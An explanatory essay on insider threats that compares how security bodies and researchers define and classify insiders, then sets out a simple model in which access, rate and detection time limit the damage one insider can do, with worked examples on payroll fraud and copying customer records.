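# Insider threats: how they are classified, and how access, skill and time limit the damage

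## What an insider is and what insiders do

An insider threat is the possibility that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will use that access, on purpose or by mistake, in a way that harms the organisation or other people. For example, a payroll clerk might add a fictitious person to the staff list, enter the number of a bank account that the clerk controls, and collect a second salary every month. The clerk does not need to break a lock or guess a password, because the employer supplied a login that gives access to the payroll. The employer also trusts the clerk to enter only real people, and may have stopped checking each new entry. The employer loses one salary a month until someone compares the payroll with the people who come to work.

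Insiders are dangerous because they have access to their employer's systems and know them well, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), a training course from a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. A payroll clerk, for example, is already past the locks and passwords that keep strangers out, and knows which changes a supervisor doesn't check.

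### Definitions

CERT, the institute's security division, began studying insiders with the US Secret Service in 2001. It defines insider threat as the potential for an individual who "has or had authorized access" to an organisation's assets to use that access, maliciously or unintentionally, in a way that could harm the organisation (Theis, 2020, *Insider Threat or Insider Risk*). Assets include people, buildings, information and technology.

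The main US government definition for general use comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises public bodies and private firms. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. That page predates the agency's revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the revision added material on remote work, artificial intelligence, visitor screening and difficult dismissals.

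The National Insider Threat Task Force, another US government body, uses narrower wording. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a guidance text from 2021 or earlier, quotes the task force's definition of an insider as any person "with authorized access", which refers to current access.

| | CERT | CISA | National Insider Threat Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former staff | Yes | Yes, including people who have only their knowledge left | No mention |
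| Contractors | Yes, with temporary staff and business partners | Yes, with vendors, custodians and repair staff | Yes, while they have authorised access |
| Physical harm | Yes, including workplace violence | Yes, including violence, terrorism and damage to equipment | Yes, including damage to facilities |
| Unintentional harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CERT and CISA agree on nearly everything in the table except knowledge. CISA's wording covers an engineer who left three years ago and remembers how to shut down a production line. CERT's wording may or may not cover that engineer, because it depends on the use of access. The task force's use of the present tense matters more, because it limits the definition to people with current authorisation. In the sabotage cases that the Software Engineering Institute collected, most of the saboteurs attacked after their employment had ended or as its end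 approached, so this definition would exclude some of them.

Definitions have also changed over time, which matters when comparing older studies with newer ones. Robb reports in *Insider Threats*, a post on a software company's blog, that CERT widened its definition in March 2017 to include unintentional acts and physical effects. Definitions also depend on the purpose of the body that writes them. The US Department of Commerce defines insider risk as harm to the security of the United States, so a payroll fraud would count only if the lost resources damaged the country. *Categories of Insider Threats*, by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US trade association, requires an act that violates law or policy, which would exclude an employee who follows every rule and still exposes a customer file. INSA reviewed more than 35 types of insider threat and concluded that the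 field has no uniform vocabulary.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) had published a single definition of "insider", but people used the word both for everyone with access and for the few who go on to do harm. In a rapid review of the literature, NPSA found that most definitions are based on access and do not mention malice. Defining the word by access is more useful, because calling someone an insider then doesn't accuse them of anything. An insider is a person, or a system such as an AI agent, that an organisation has given legitimate access to its premises, data, systems or money. Someone whose access should have ended but still works remains an insider. The insider threat is the possibility of harm through that access, though most insiders never cause any harm worth recording.

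### The kinds of harmful act

The payroll clerk's offence is fraud, which CERT defines as an insider changing, adding or deleting an organisation's data without permission for personal gain, or stealing information that leads to fraud, such as credit card numbers. Payroll is the first example Theis gives. In a case from the institute's course, employees with access to licensing records created false driving licences, which criminals used to commit $250,000 of fraud.

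IT sabotage is the use of information technology to harm a particular organisation or person, for instance by deleting data or bringing down systems. A system administrator at a manufacturing plant, whom the company had passed over for promotion, resigned after planting a logic bomb, which is hidden code that runs when some condition is met, such as a date. It deleted the software that ran the plant. The Software Engineering Institute puts the damage at $10 million, and the company laid off 80 employees.

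Insiders who steal intellectual property take designs, formulas, source code or confidential customer information. One research scientist downloaded 38,000 documents containing trade secrets before leaving for a competitor; the course gives their value as $400 million. This kind of theft differs from fraud in what the thief wants the information for. A salesman who takes a customer list to a new employer steals intellectual property, while a clerk who sells the same customers' card numbers commits fraud.

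CERT defines national security espionage as passing information about national defence to a foreign government or faction, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help the foreign nation. A typical example is a defence analyst who hands radar plans to a foreign intelligence officer. Theis distinguishes spies who volunteer, spies whom a foreign service recruits when they are already in their jobs, and spies whom it sends to get such jobs. CISA also counts the theft of trade secrets for economic advantage as espionage, while INSA puts espionage and the theft of intellectual property in one category.

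Workplace violence differs somewhat from other insider threats because the access that matters is usually entry to a building. An employee assaulting a supervisor is an obvious example, but CISA also counts threats, harassment, bullying and even offensive jokes.

A single incident often fits more than one of these categories. Of the 1,135 cases that the institute had sorted by kind in 2017, 359 involved fraud alone, 180 theft of intellectual property alone, 156 sabotage alone and 150 espionage, while 72 combined two or three of fraud, theft and sabotage. An attack made through a computer can also have physical effects. One saboteur used an industrial control system to release 800,000 litres of raw sewage. In another of the institute's cases, an insider looked up a person's address in a database, which would look like one routine query in a computer log, and gave it to an acquaintance, who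 then injured that person.

### Malicious, careless and manipulated insiders

A payroll clerk's login can lead to harm in several ways, depending on what the clerk intends and knows. A clerk who adds a fake employee to the payroll is a malicious insider, someone who intends to gain from the act or hurt the organisation.

A careless clerk might send the whole salary file to the wrong address. CISA classes such lapses as negligent if the insider knows the rule and ignores it, and as accidental if the insider makes a mistake. Its examples of negligence include holding a secure door open for a stranger and ignoring notices to install security updates. Some lapses happen with permission. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describes how CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under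 a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security.

Estimates of how common carelessness is depend heavily on who collects the cases. Carl Windsor, the security chief of Fortinet, told SecureWorld that routine negligence accounts for most of the data that insiders lose, but this is an impression, and his firm sells security products. In the institute's collection, only 135 of the 1,135 sorted cases are unintentional. But its researchers draw on court documents, interviews and media reports, and mistakes such as misdirected emails seldom lead to court cases or news coverage.

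Suppose the clerk receives a forged message, apparently from a colleague, asking for next month's salary to go to a new bank account, and makes the change. The clerk is a manipulated insider, who unknowingly provides the access for an outsider's plan. CISA classifies such cases as accidental, whereas CERT gives them their own category among unintentional incidents, alongside accidental disclosure, lost paper records and lost equipment. CERT's separation makes practical sense because, unlike an ordinary mistake, a deception is planned by someone who picks the target and can try again. A coerced insider, who acts under threat, differs from a manipulated one in knowing what they are doing, even if they would rather not do it.

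An outsider who steals the clerk's password and logs in alone is not an insider, because the employer never chose to trust that person. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI* points out that an attacker with stolen credentials can at first look just like the employee, and that the signs come later, when the account is used to open unfamiliar files or departs from its usual routine. The thief has the clerk's permissions but has to look around, not knowing the office as the clerk does. Such intruders tend to do what malicious insiders do, such as planting harmful code, creating hidden accounts and copying out data, which is why the Software Engineering Institute argues that controls against insiders also help against outsiders.

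Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, speaking to SecureWorld, sorts insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. The compromised category includes stolen credentials, so a count on this basis will be higher than one limited to people the organisation trusted.

### Four basic controls

Least privilege is the rule that each user gets only the access their task needs. New Jersey's state cybersecurity agency, NJCCIC, recommends it in *Insider Threats* as a protection against theft, espionage and sabotage. Under this rule, the payroll clerk might be able to correct hours and addresses but not create an employee record. Permissions need updating because jobs change and old access can remain. In one of the institute's cases, a company demoted a system administrator without removing their privileges, which the administrator used to plant a logic bomb meant to delete every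 file on every server. Even up-to-date permissions cannot prevent every theft, because insiders who stole intellectual property typically used access they had for their work. An employer cannot deny a research scientist access to the research, for example.

Separation of duties means that a sensitive action needs two or more people. For example, a clerk enters a new employee in the payroll system, which pays only after a manager in another department confirms that the person exists. The rule fails if the two collude to split a fake employee's salary, if the manager approves everything unread, or if the clerk knows the manager's password and can do both steps. The last case is a realistic worry, since the Software Engineering Institute's list of warning signs that employers missed before acts of sabotage includes staff who shared passwords, demanded them from subordinates or used colleagues'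 unattended machines.

Monitoring means recording what users do and looking for actions that do not fit. It leaves the clerk free to act but shortens the time before someone notices. One search that CERT built in its laboratory finds people whose accounts the company has just disabled, then lists large messages they sent to outside addresses during the previous 30 days. Monitoring is difficult because nearly everyone being observed is doing their job. Technical records can also come too late. Theis reports that in CERT's cases, behavioural signs were available before technical ones, and warns that technical indicators alone may detect an incident without preventing it. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), research cited in CISA's 2026 guide put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days.

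Removing access means closing a person's accounts and taking back their keys, badges and equipment when they leave or no longer need them. The third edition of CERT's guide to common-sense measures, from the Software Engineering Institute, already listed closing computer access after termination as one of its numbered practices. For involuntary departures, CISA now also advises employers to coordinate with IT and security staff and to prevent unescorted visits afterwards, as Security Today reports. However, an employer can only close the routes it knows about, and some saboteurs created hidden accounts before they left or planted code that ran after they had gone. Removing access at one site also does not remove it at another. A subcontractor at an energy management facility had lost access to their own employer's premises after a dispute but could still enter the client's facility, where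 they broke the glass over the emergency power button and shut down computers that regulated the exchange of electricity between power grids.

An insider is someone whom an organisation has trusted and let in. One insider, a payroll clerk, took an extra salary each month. Another, a research scientist, left with documents worth $400 million, and a third, a subcontractor, needed little more than a way into the building. Access, skill and time limit the harm that one such person can do.

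## Classifying insiders by access, capability, motive and opportunity

A database administrator and an accounts clerk at the same company are both insiders, but they can do different kinds of harm. Suppose the administrator can copy any record in the customer database and switch off the log of who has opened which records, but cannot approve spending. The clerk enters suppliers' invoices and can approve payments of up to $5,000 without a second signature, but cannot open the customer database. Both are in debt. The administrator copies the customers' card numbers and sells them, while the clerk invents a supplier and pays its invoices into a private bank account.

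Researchers have classified insiders in many ways because they needed the categories for different jobs. For example, an auditor wants to know whose actions will show up in a log, while an investigator wants to know why an insider acted. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 214 works, summarises more than a dozen classifications.

### Who shows up in the log

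One of the earliest classifications of insiders is in James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a report written for a customer that wanted to make better use of its audit trails, the records of who used a computer and for what. These records were useful mainly for spotting people who opened files without permission, and the report considers which other kinds of misuse they could reveal.

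One classification depends on whether a person has permission to use the computer and whether they have permission to use the particular data or program. Someone without permission to use the computer is an external penetrator, even if they work in the building. Someone who may use the computer but not the data is an internal penetrator. A person who has both permissions and misuses them commits misfeasance, the wrongful use of a power that one legitimately holds.

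James P. Anderson Co. ranked three kinds of user by how hard they are to detect. The easiest to detect is the masquerader, who logs in with someone else's name and password. The computer cannot distinguish the two people, but the masquerader's activity is added to the real user's, so an auditor can look for logins at odd hours, more sessions than usual or unusually large amounts of data.

A legitimate user who misuses their own access is harder to spot, because there may be no extra activity to find. According to the report, an auditor would probably never have a satisfactory statistical method for catching someone who printed Snoopy calendars or extracted two extra records. Large transfers and heavy use of computer time should still stand out.

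The clandestine user, who has or can seize supervisory control of the machine, is the hardest to detect. Such a person can work below the level that the log records, or suppress the logging. The report suggests continually comparing the operating system with a clean reference copy, and having each major part of the machine keep its own log, so that an intruder would have to suppress all of them.

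In the example, the clerk is a legitimate user committing misfeasance. The administrator is too, as long as they copy the card numbers with ordinary queries and leave the log running. If they switch the log off, they become a clandestine user, and the theft may go unnoticed for months.

Later writers usually call the legitimate user a "misfeasor", and some have changed what the other terms cover. A Hofstra University lecture slide, *Three Classes of Intruders*, describes the masquerader as an outsider, whereas in the 1980 report the masquerader could also be an employee using a colleague's password. *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan, 2020) distinguishes internal from external masqueraders. Only the internal ones are insiders, and a search for unusual behaviour is less likely to find them because they can imitate how their colleagues normally behave.

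Classifications differ on which insiders are hardest to catch. Bellovin's 2008 classification, which Homoliak and colleagues summarise, divided insider attacks into misuse of access, bypassing of defences and failures of access control. Bellovin considered misuse of access the hardest to detect, but had no separate category for people who control the log. The 1980 ordering seems right if the administrator can erase the evidence.

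### What the insider knows about the system

Magklaras and Furnell published a classification in 2002 because they found Anderson's too simple for assessing threat. They wanted to predict how likely each user was to misuse a system, and they classified people by their role in the system, their reason for misusing it and the traces the misuse leaves.

Insiders' roles depend mainly on their knowledge of the system. System masters, such as a head system administrator, have full administrative privileges over most of the system. Advanced users lack those privileges but know how the system works internally and where it may be weak. Application users, such as the accounts clerk, run standard programs like email and usually have access only to what those programs need, so any abuse is likely to involve the same programs.

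Magklaras and Furnell list database administrators as advanced users, alongside programmers and former system masters. This makes sense if access is measured by the number of machines a person controls, since a database administrator may control one server out of fifty, but it makes much less sense if that server holds everything worth stealing.

Reasons for misuse are either intentional or accidental. The intentional ones are data theft, revenge, covering up unprofessional behaviour, and deliberately ignoring a security rule. The last category also covers any goal not on the list. The administrator who sells card numbers fits under data theft. The clerk's fake supplier has no category of its own, so it falls under ignoring a security rule, which suggests that the scheme suits computer departments better than finance departments.

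The traces can appear in the operating system, in network traffic or in the hardware. Magklaras and Furnell chose these because software can look for them automatically, whereas information about motives is often subjective and prone to error. They proposed a threat score that a program would calculate by adding three parts: the user's role and access to sensitive data and equipment; the programs, files and network services they use; and earlier incidents. However, they left the weights for later work and had no data to test the score. In a follow-up, *A preliminary model of end user sophistication for insider threat prediction* (2005), they worked on measuring users' technical skill.

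### How much the insider's access is worth

Bishop and Gates, in *Defining the Insider Threat* (2008), separate two things that insiders do. Some use their legitimate access to break a security policy, as when an employee leaks a confidential file that they are allowed to read. Others use their access to gain further access that they were not granted. For instance, a user with an ordinary login might exploit a software flaw to take full control of the machine, or a clerk might guess a manager's password to approve a payment of $50,000.

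This distinction helps explain why a control failed. The company can repair a flaw that an employee exploited. If the employee instead misused access they had been granted, the permission system worked as intended, so the company has to reduce the permission, involve a second person or watch how the employee uses it.

Bishop and Gates also argued in the paper that people can be insiders to different degrees. They objected to definitions that count everyone inside an organisation equally, and asked instead what each person can access. If the worry is that printed documents will leave the building, a janitor is an insider and employees who work from home are not. If the worry is source code, the employees could be the insiders and the janitor an outsider.

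To grade its insiders, an organisation first lists the things whose loss would hurt it, such as financial documents, executives' email and source code. Senior executives and security administrators then assign values to sets of access rights, including physical entry. The organisation then works out who holds each set, counting contractors, cleaners and visitors as well as employees. The people who can reach the most valuable things pose the greatest risk. The organisation cannot rely on job titles alone, because people often have more or less access than their titles suggest, and some access, such as being in the building after 5 p.m., has nothing to do with a job.

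The values may be single numbers, which put everyone in one order, or lists of numbers, which may not. Suppose the company scores access to customer data and access to payments from 0 to 10. The administrator scores 8 and 0, and the clerk scores 1 and 5. Neither has the higher score in both categories, so the scores alone don't rank one above the other. Bishop and Gates suggest measuring how far each person falls short of the smallest combination of scores that covers them both, which here is 8 and 5. If the company adds up the shortfalls, the administrator is 5 points short and the clerk is 7, so the administrator poses the greater risk. A company could get the opposite result by giving payments more weight.

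Khan and colleagues find this model useful for adjusting security to the threat each person poses, but object that it never defines "insider". That is a fair criticism of a paper about definitions, but the omission matters less to a company that already knows whom it has given access to and wants to decide whom to monitor.

Bishop and Gates developed the idea further with other researchers. In *Case Studies of an Insider Framework*, Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2009) argued that a graded definition also covers threats that a simple boundary misses, such as outsiders who manipulate staff. In later work, they defined insiders by the gaps between the policy an organisation intends and the one its computers enforce. The clerk's approval limit leaves such a gap. The company intends the clerk to pay real suppliers, but the payment system checks only that each invoice is below $5,000.

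According to Homoliak and colleagues, Cole and Ring (2005) also looked at access but sorted people by their relationship to the organisation. A pure insider is a regular employee with the access the job needs, and an elevated pure insider has privileged access. Inside associates, such as guards, cleaners and contractors, have limited access, usually entry to a building. Inside affiliates are employees' relatives, friends or clients, who might borrow or steal a pass, and outside affiliates are strangers who get in through, for example, an unprotected wireless network. Most affiliates would not count as insiders under a definition that requires the organisation's trust.

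### Access, authority and knowledge

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide for nuclear facilities and transport, *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2008), insiders can get round protective measures more easily than outsiders because they have access rights, authority and knowledge. The IAEA replaced the guide in 2020 with a revision that discusses insiders' attributes separately from their motivations.

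Access is what a person can enter, open, read or change. Authority is the power to approve actions or direct other people. Knowledge is understanding how the systems and their safeguards work. At a nuclear plant, for example, a storekeeper with a key to the fuel store has access. A shift manager who signs the form for moving fuel has authority, even if they never enter the store. An engineer who knows that staff test the alarm every Tuesday morning has knowledge that could help a thief decide when to steal the fuel.

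Someone with authority can use other people's access. A shift manager can order the storekeeper to bring out a container, and the storekeeper may have no reason to suspect anything. Least privilege alone would not prevent this, because the manager's own permissions may already be minimal. Separation of duties would help, provided the second person doesn't report to the manager.

Knowledge is the only one of the three that an employer cannot take back. A company can close an account in minutes and end a manager's power to sign forms the same day, but the engineer will still remember the alarm tests after leaving. CISA's definition of an insider covers people who leave with such knowledge.

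In *Fighting computer crime* (1998), Donn Parker, an American specialist in computer crime, drew on a 30-year career in which he interviewed more than 200 offenders and their victims. He considered the most dangerous people to be those with the skills, knowledge, resources, authority and motivation to misuse information. Writers often shorten this list to SKRAM. *Can S.K.R.A.M. Support Quantified Risk Analysis of Computer Related Crime?*, an article on profiling offenders, connects it with the motive, opportunity and means that detectives look for. Skills, knowledge and resources make up the means, and authority creates much of the opportunity.

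Parker usefully separates skill from knowledge. The administrator has the skill to write a program that copies a million records overnight, and knows which table holds the card numbers. The clerk may have no unusual skills, but knows that nobody checks new suppliers whose invoices are under $5,000, and that knowledge is enough for the fraud.

*Re-Thinking Online Offenders' SKRAM*, by Maimon, Hinton and colleagues, replaces one of Parker's five terms, authority, with access. This reverses the ranking of the two employees in the example. The administrator has far more access than the clerk but less authority, because the clerk can commit the company's money and the administrator cannot.

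Parker had also considered whole occupations in his earlier *Computer Crime* (1989), a National Institute of Justice manual for investigators and prosecutors. Its appendix on the risks of data-processing jobs has separate entries for data entry clerks and database administrators.

### Why the insider acts

The fraud triangle is the best-known account of why trusted people steal. It goes back to Donald Cressey, an American criminologist who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers around 1950, though later writers named it. Its three elements are pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. In the example, the clerk's debts are the pressure, and the approval limit provides the opportunity. The clerk might rationalise the theft by thinking that they will return the money or that the company underpays its staff.

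People who mean no harm can also rationalise breaking the rules. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2024), a review of 82 papers, gives the example of an employee who shares a password with a colleague because nobody seems to care about such a small breach. It suggests that employers can counter these excuses with clear written policies that they enforce.

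The triangle describes the conditions for a fraud but not its size. A clerk who takes $200 and a finance director who takes $20 million may both have debts, an opportunity and an excuse. A later version, the fraud diamond, usually adds the offender's capability as a fourth element, which brings it closer to Parker's list.

Ruohonen and Saddiqa also describe situational crime prevention, a theory that a crime needs both a motive and an opportunity, so removing either one can often prevent it. Employers can control opportunity more easily than motives such as debt, for example by requiring a second signature.

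Other classifications go into more detail about motive, and Homoliak and colleagues summarise several of them. Shaw and Fischer's 2005 typology has eight kinds of offender, including avengers, who act impulsively over a perceived injustice, and proprietors, who feel that they own the systems they manage and would rather destroy them than give up control. Hayden's 1999 typology lists traitors, zealots, browsers and the well-intentioned. Browsers look, out of curiosity, at files they have no need to see.

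Cole and Ring divided insiders into those who decide on their own to act, those whom a third party recruits and those whom a third party plants in the organisation, in rising order of threat. A planted insider may spend a long time earning trust before stealing anything, and could gain much more access than an angry employee who acts within a week. In such cases, motive also affects how much harm is done, because it determines how patient the insider is and who helps them.

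The CERT profiles that Cappelli and colleagues set out in 2012 combine an insider's motive, act and job. The typical saboteur is a disgruntled technical employee with administrative privileges. The typical fraudster is a junior employee without a technical background, who acts from greed or financial need and often continues for a long time. Both technical and non-technical staff steal intellectual property.

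### Two employees under each scheme

The administrator and the clerk fall into the following categories if both act deliberately and use their own accounts.

| Scheme | Database administrator who sells card numbers | Accounts clerk who pays a fake supplier |
|---|---|---|
| James P. Anderson Co. | Legitimate user (misfeasor), or clandestine user after switching off the log | Legitimate user (misfeasor) |
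| Magklaras and Furnell | Advanced user; intentional, data theft | Application user; intentional, no specific category |
| Bishop and Gates, type of act | Misuse of granted access | Misuse of granted access |
| Bishop and Gates, degree | High for customer data, none for payments | Low for customer data, moderate for payments |
| Cole and Ring | Elevated pure insider; self-motivated | Pure insider; self-motivated |
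| Parker | High skill and technical knowledge, little authority, financial motive | Little technical skill, knowledge of payment checks, some authority, financial motive |
| Fraud triangle | Debt, access to the card numbers, an excuse | Debt, the approval limit, an excuse |
| IAEA | Broad access, little authority, knowledge of the database | Narrow access, some authority, knowledge of payment checks |
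| CERT profiles | Fraud by the act, but closer to a saboteur by job | Fraud |

Neither the fraud triangle nor the type of act in Bishop and Gates's scheme distinguishes between the two employees. Under most of the other classifications the administrator is more dangerous, but ranking by authority alone puts the clerk first. Selling card numbers counts as fraud, and the typical fraudster in the CERT profiles has no technical background, so the profiles fit the clerk well and the administrator badly.

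These disagreements cause trouble mainly when a company uses a classification for a purpose it wasn't designed for. A company that ranked its staff by technical knowledge, for example, might watch the administrator closely but let the clerk approve invoices unchecked for years.

### Whether an insider acts, and how much harm follows

Motive mainly affects whether an insider tries to do harm. Debt, anger, ideology and a ready excuse all make an attempt more likely, but they have little effect on how much the person could take. If the administrator and the clerk swapped debts, the maximum each could steal would not change.

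Access and capability affect how much harm an insider can do. Access determines what an insider can damage without special effort, and an insider with authority can also get other people to open things or make payments. Skill and knowledge let an insider gain further access, work faster or avoid detection. Of these schemes, Bishop and Gates's grades come closest to measuring what an insider can reach, but they cover only the access that the organisation knows about.

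Opportunity affects both whether an insider steals and how much they can take. A $5,000 approval limit tempts a clerk because nobody else looks at smaller invoices, but it also caps what the clerk can take with each one. Lowering the limit to $500 would make each theft smaller and might discourage the clerk from starting, since stealing the same amount would take ten times as many invoices.

Time gets little attention in these schemes, although a clerk who takes $5,000 a month for ten years steals $600,000. Anderson's ordering is relevant to time because an insider who is hard to detect can usually continue for longer. The IAEA's 2020 guide also specifically covers protracted theft, in which an insider removes material a little at a time. But none of the schemes classifies insiders by how long they have to act, so a model of the most damage one person can do has to add time to access and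 capability.

### Do the categories help?

The main objection to these classifications is that people often assign the labels after an incident, when the labels can no longer predict anything. For example, Shaw and Fischer's "career thieves" take a job to steal, but nobody can tell that a new employee is one until that person has stolen something or carelessly revealed the plan.

The profiles may also describe the wrong people. Cole and Ring based their profile of the low-end insider on offenders who had been caught, and believed that most of the more capable ones had not been. Their high-end insider is hard-working, ambitious and apparently trustworthy, with good leadership skills, a description that also fits many of an employer's best staff.

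Even a good set of warning signs would pick out mostly innocent people, because so few employees do serious harm. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 employees will steal. A test that identifies 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 500 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be thieves.

There is also little evidence for improving the categories. Ruohonen and Saddiqa consider the categories' practical value for empirical research unclear, because organisations and public authorities don't publish convenient datasets on the insiders they catch. Researchers have therefore tested their models in other ways. A team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built a statistical model that estimates risk from behaviour such as signs of stress and disgruntlement. Its ratings agreed strongly with those of human resources professionals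 and managers on a set of sample scenarios. This agreement is encouraging, but the professionals could be wrong about who will do harm, and the model would then repeat their mistakes.

The usual reply is that classifications help organisations choose controls, which does not require predicting what any individual will do. Ruohonen and Saddiqa note that an organisation that knows its valuable assets can work out which kinds of insider are plausible. For instance, a ministry might worry about politically motivated leaks, and a manufacturer about employees who take designs to a competitor. *VISTA* (Renaud, Warkentin and colleagues, 2023) classifies insider threats and gives strategies for reducing each one.

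Different categories call for different controls. Stronger login checks work against masqueraders but do nothing about a clerk who uses their own account. Limits on the size of transfers restrict people who misuse the access they were granted, while repairing software flaws stops those who try to gain more access. Training may help a careless employee but is unlikely to change the mind of a planted one.

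The reply is much stronger for access and capability than for motive. A company can find out which employees can approve payments or alter the log, and act on that before anything goes wrong. It usually can't find out who is secretly in debt, and trying might damage the trust that keeps other employees honest. In the example, the company could have sent a copy of the database log to a server that no database administrator controls, without knowing which administrator was going to steal.

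## A simple model of the most damage one insider can do

The most damage an insider can do depends on their reach, rate and window. Reach (V) is the total value of everything they can harm with access they hold or can obtain. Rate (r) is the damage they can do per unit of time. The window (T) is the time from their first harmful act until someone stops them.

Suppose an accounts clerk can make payments from an account that holds $300,000. The clerk can't steal more than $300,000 from it, however long the theft goes on. If the clerk can take at most $5,000 a month and an auditor arrives after a year, the clerk can't steal more than $60,000 either. Both limits apply at once, so the smaller one decides the outcome:

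D ≤ min(V, r × T)

D is the most damage the insider can do, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets. The fastest rate the insider can keep up is r, and V and r × T must be in the same unit, such as dollars or records. Many insiders do much less damage than D because they lose their nerve or need only a certain sum. The formula is a simplification for comparing controls and is not based on data on insiders.

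Skill affects the damage through the other terms, so it does not have its own letter. An insider who finds a software flaw and takes over a second server increases V. One who writes a script, a short program that repeats a task automatically, increases r. An insider who can edit the log may also increase T, because the theft takes longer to discover.

Speed can also increase reach. There are 456,976 possible passwords of four lower-case letters. An employee who types one guess every five seconds would need about 635 hours to try them all on a colleague's account, while a program that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second. This is one reason many systems lock an account after a few wrong guesses.

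### Two million records, by hand and by script

Suppose an employee who has just resigned can open 2,000,000 customer records and has two weeks' notice, or 80 working hours, left. If the employee copies 100 records an hour by hand, they can take 8,000, or 0.4% of the total. Time is the limit here, because copying every record at that speed would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

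Now suppose the employee writes a script that copies 1 million records an hour. It could copy 80 million records in 80 hours, but the employee has access to only 2 million, so access is now the limit and the script finishes in two hours. If someone notices the script and stops it after one hour, the employee leaves with 1 million records, which halves the company's loss.

| Situation | Reach (V) | Rate × window (r × T) | Most records lost | What sets the limit |
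|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 80 hours | 2,000,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | Time |
| By hand, 40 hours | 2,000,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Time |
| By hand, 80 hours, access to half the records | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | Time |
| Script, 80 hours | 2,000,000 | 80,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Access |
| Script, 40 hours | 2,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Access |
| Script, 80 hours, access to half the records | 1,000,000 | 80,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Access |
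| Script, stopped after one hour | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Time |

If an employee copies records by hand, halving the notice period protects 4,000 records, while removing access to half the database protects none. If the employee uses the script, removing that access protects half the database, and halving the notice period makes no difference. With 80 hours available, the limit on the damage switches from time to access at 25,000 records an hour, the speed at which the employee could just finish copying the whole database.

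Automation therefore makes access, rather than time, the main limit on damage. A company may have given its staff broad permissions for years without much harm, because nobody could copy more than a few thousand records before leaving. Once staff can write scripts, the same permissions expose the whole database. Detection still helps, but only if it takes less than two hours. CISA's 2026 guide cites an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident, which would be far too slow.

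### Which control lowers which term

Least privilege lowers V. If the employee needs only the 200,000 customers in one region, the script can take only those, although it will now finish in 12 minutes. Backups also lower V for sabotage, because a company that can restore a deleted database loses much less, but they don't reduce the damage from a stolen copy. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) lists secure backups as one practice and combines least privilege and separation of duties in another.

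Those two controls affect different terms, however. Separation of duties mainly lowers r, because it slows each sensitive action to the speed of the second person. If a manager has to approve every export of 100 records and can check six an hour, even a script gets only 600 records an hour. (If the manager refuses an export altogether, those records drop out of V as well.)

Transaction limits also lower r if they cap the total over a period of time. A clerk who can approve any invoice up to $5,000 could steal $5 million overnight by using a script to submit 1,000 invoices for that amount. A limit of $20,000 a week would prevent this, whatever the size of each invoice.

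Defenders shorten the time T by detecting the insider and promptly removing their access. Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, argued in Times Higher Education that time is the right measure of how secure a network is. Under his rule, a network is secure if its protection holds for longer than the defenders need to detect an attack and react to it. In his example of a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection, detection and the police response together take 121 seconds, so the robbers have that long.

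An insider is in much the same position as the robbers, since the employer has already let the insider past the protection. The window is then the time to detect the harm plus the time to react. If a company spots the script within ten minutes but waits until the next morning for a manager's permission to close the account, the quick detection doesn't reduce the damage, because the script finished the evening before.

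Khan and colleagues cite a study in which a major US bank's databases received about 17 million queries in 19 hours, or roughly 250 a second, so computers have to do most of the detecting. Monitoring programs can compare how many queries a user makes in an hour, and how much data those queries return, with that user's normal pattern. The script would stand out on both counts, whereas an employee copying 100 records an hour might not.

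Computers can also respond to abuse automatically. Montrieux, de Lemos and Bailey (2019), in *Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures*, describe systems that watch how people use their access and change their permissions when they detect abuse. They argue that human administrators alone are too slow, and warn that an administrator without a complete view of everyone's access may make a change that does more harm than the abuse. An automatic system could make the same mistake faster, for example by locking out a hospital's pharmacists on a busy night.

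A recent case shows that a dismissed employee may need only minutes to do serious damage. A contractor in Washington fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter by video call and closed Sohaib's account during the call, but left Muneeb's open. According to Information Age's *Double trouble*, Muneeb then issued commands for 56 minutes and deleted about 96 databases of US government data. Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* reports that the deletion began within six minutes. It also reports that Muneeb signed a plea deal but later tried to withdraw it. The contractor could have protected most of the databases by closing both accounts before the call.

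Rate and window also affect each other, because an insider who works slowly is harder to detect. Suppose an alert goes off when someone copies more than 500 records an hour. An employee who knows this can set the script to copy 499 an hour, which yields about 40,000 records in 80 hours. That is five times what the employee could copy by hand, but only 2% of the database. An employee who hasn't resigned could run the same script for a year of working hours and take about 1,000,000. A second alert based on each person's monthly total would catch this, so companies need limits over both short and long periods.

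### Where the formula fails

The formula works best for harm that builds up steadily, such as copying similar records or paying false invoices, and worst for acts that take a few seconds and can't be undone. For example, if an administrator destroys the only copy of the key to the company's encrypted database, all 2,000,000 records become unreadable at once. The formula still gives the correct ceiling, V, but the time limit offers no protection, because noticing the act a minute later doesn't bring back the key.

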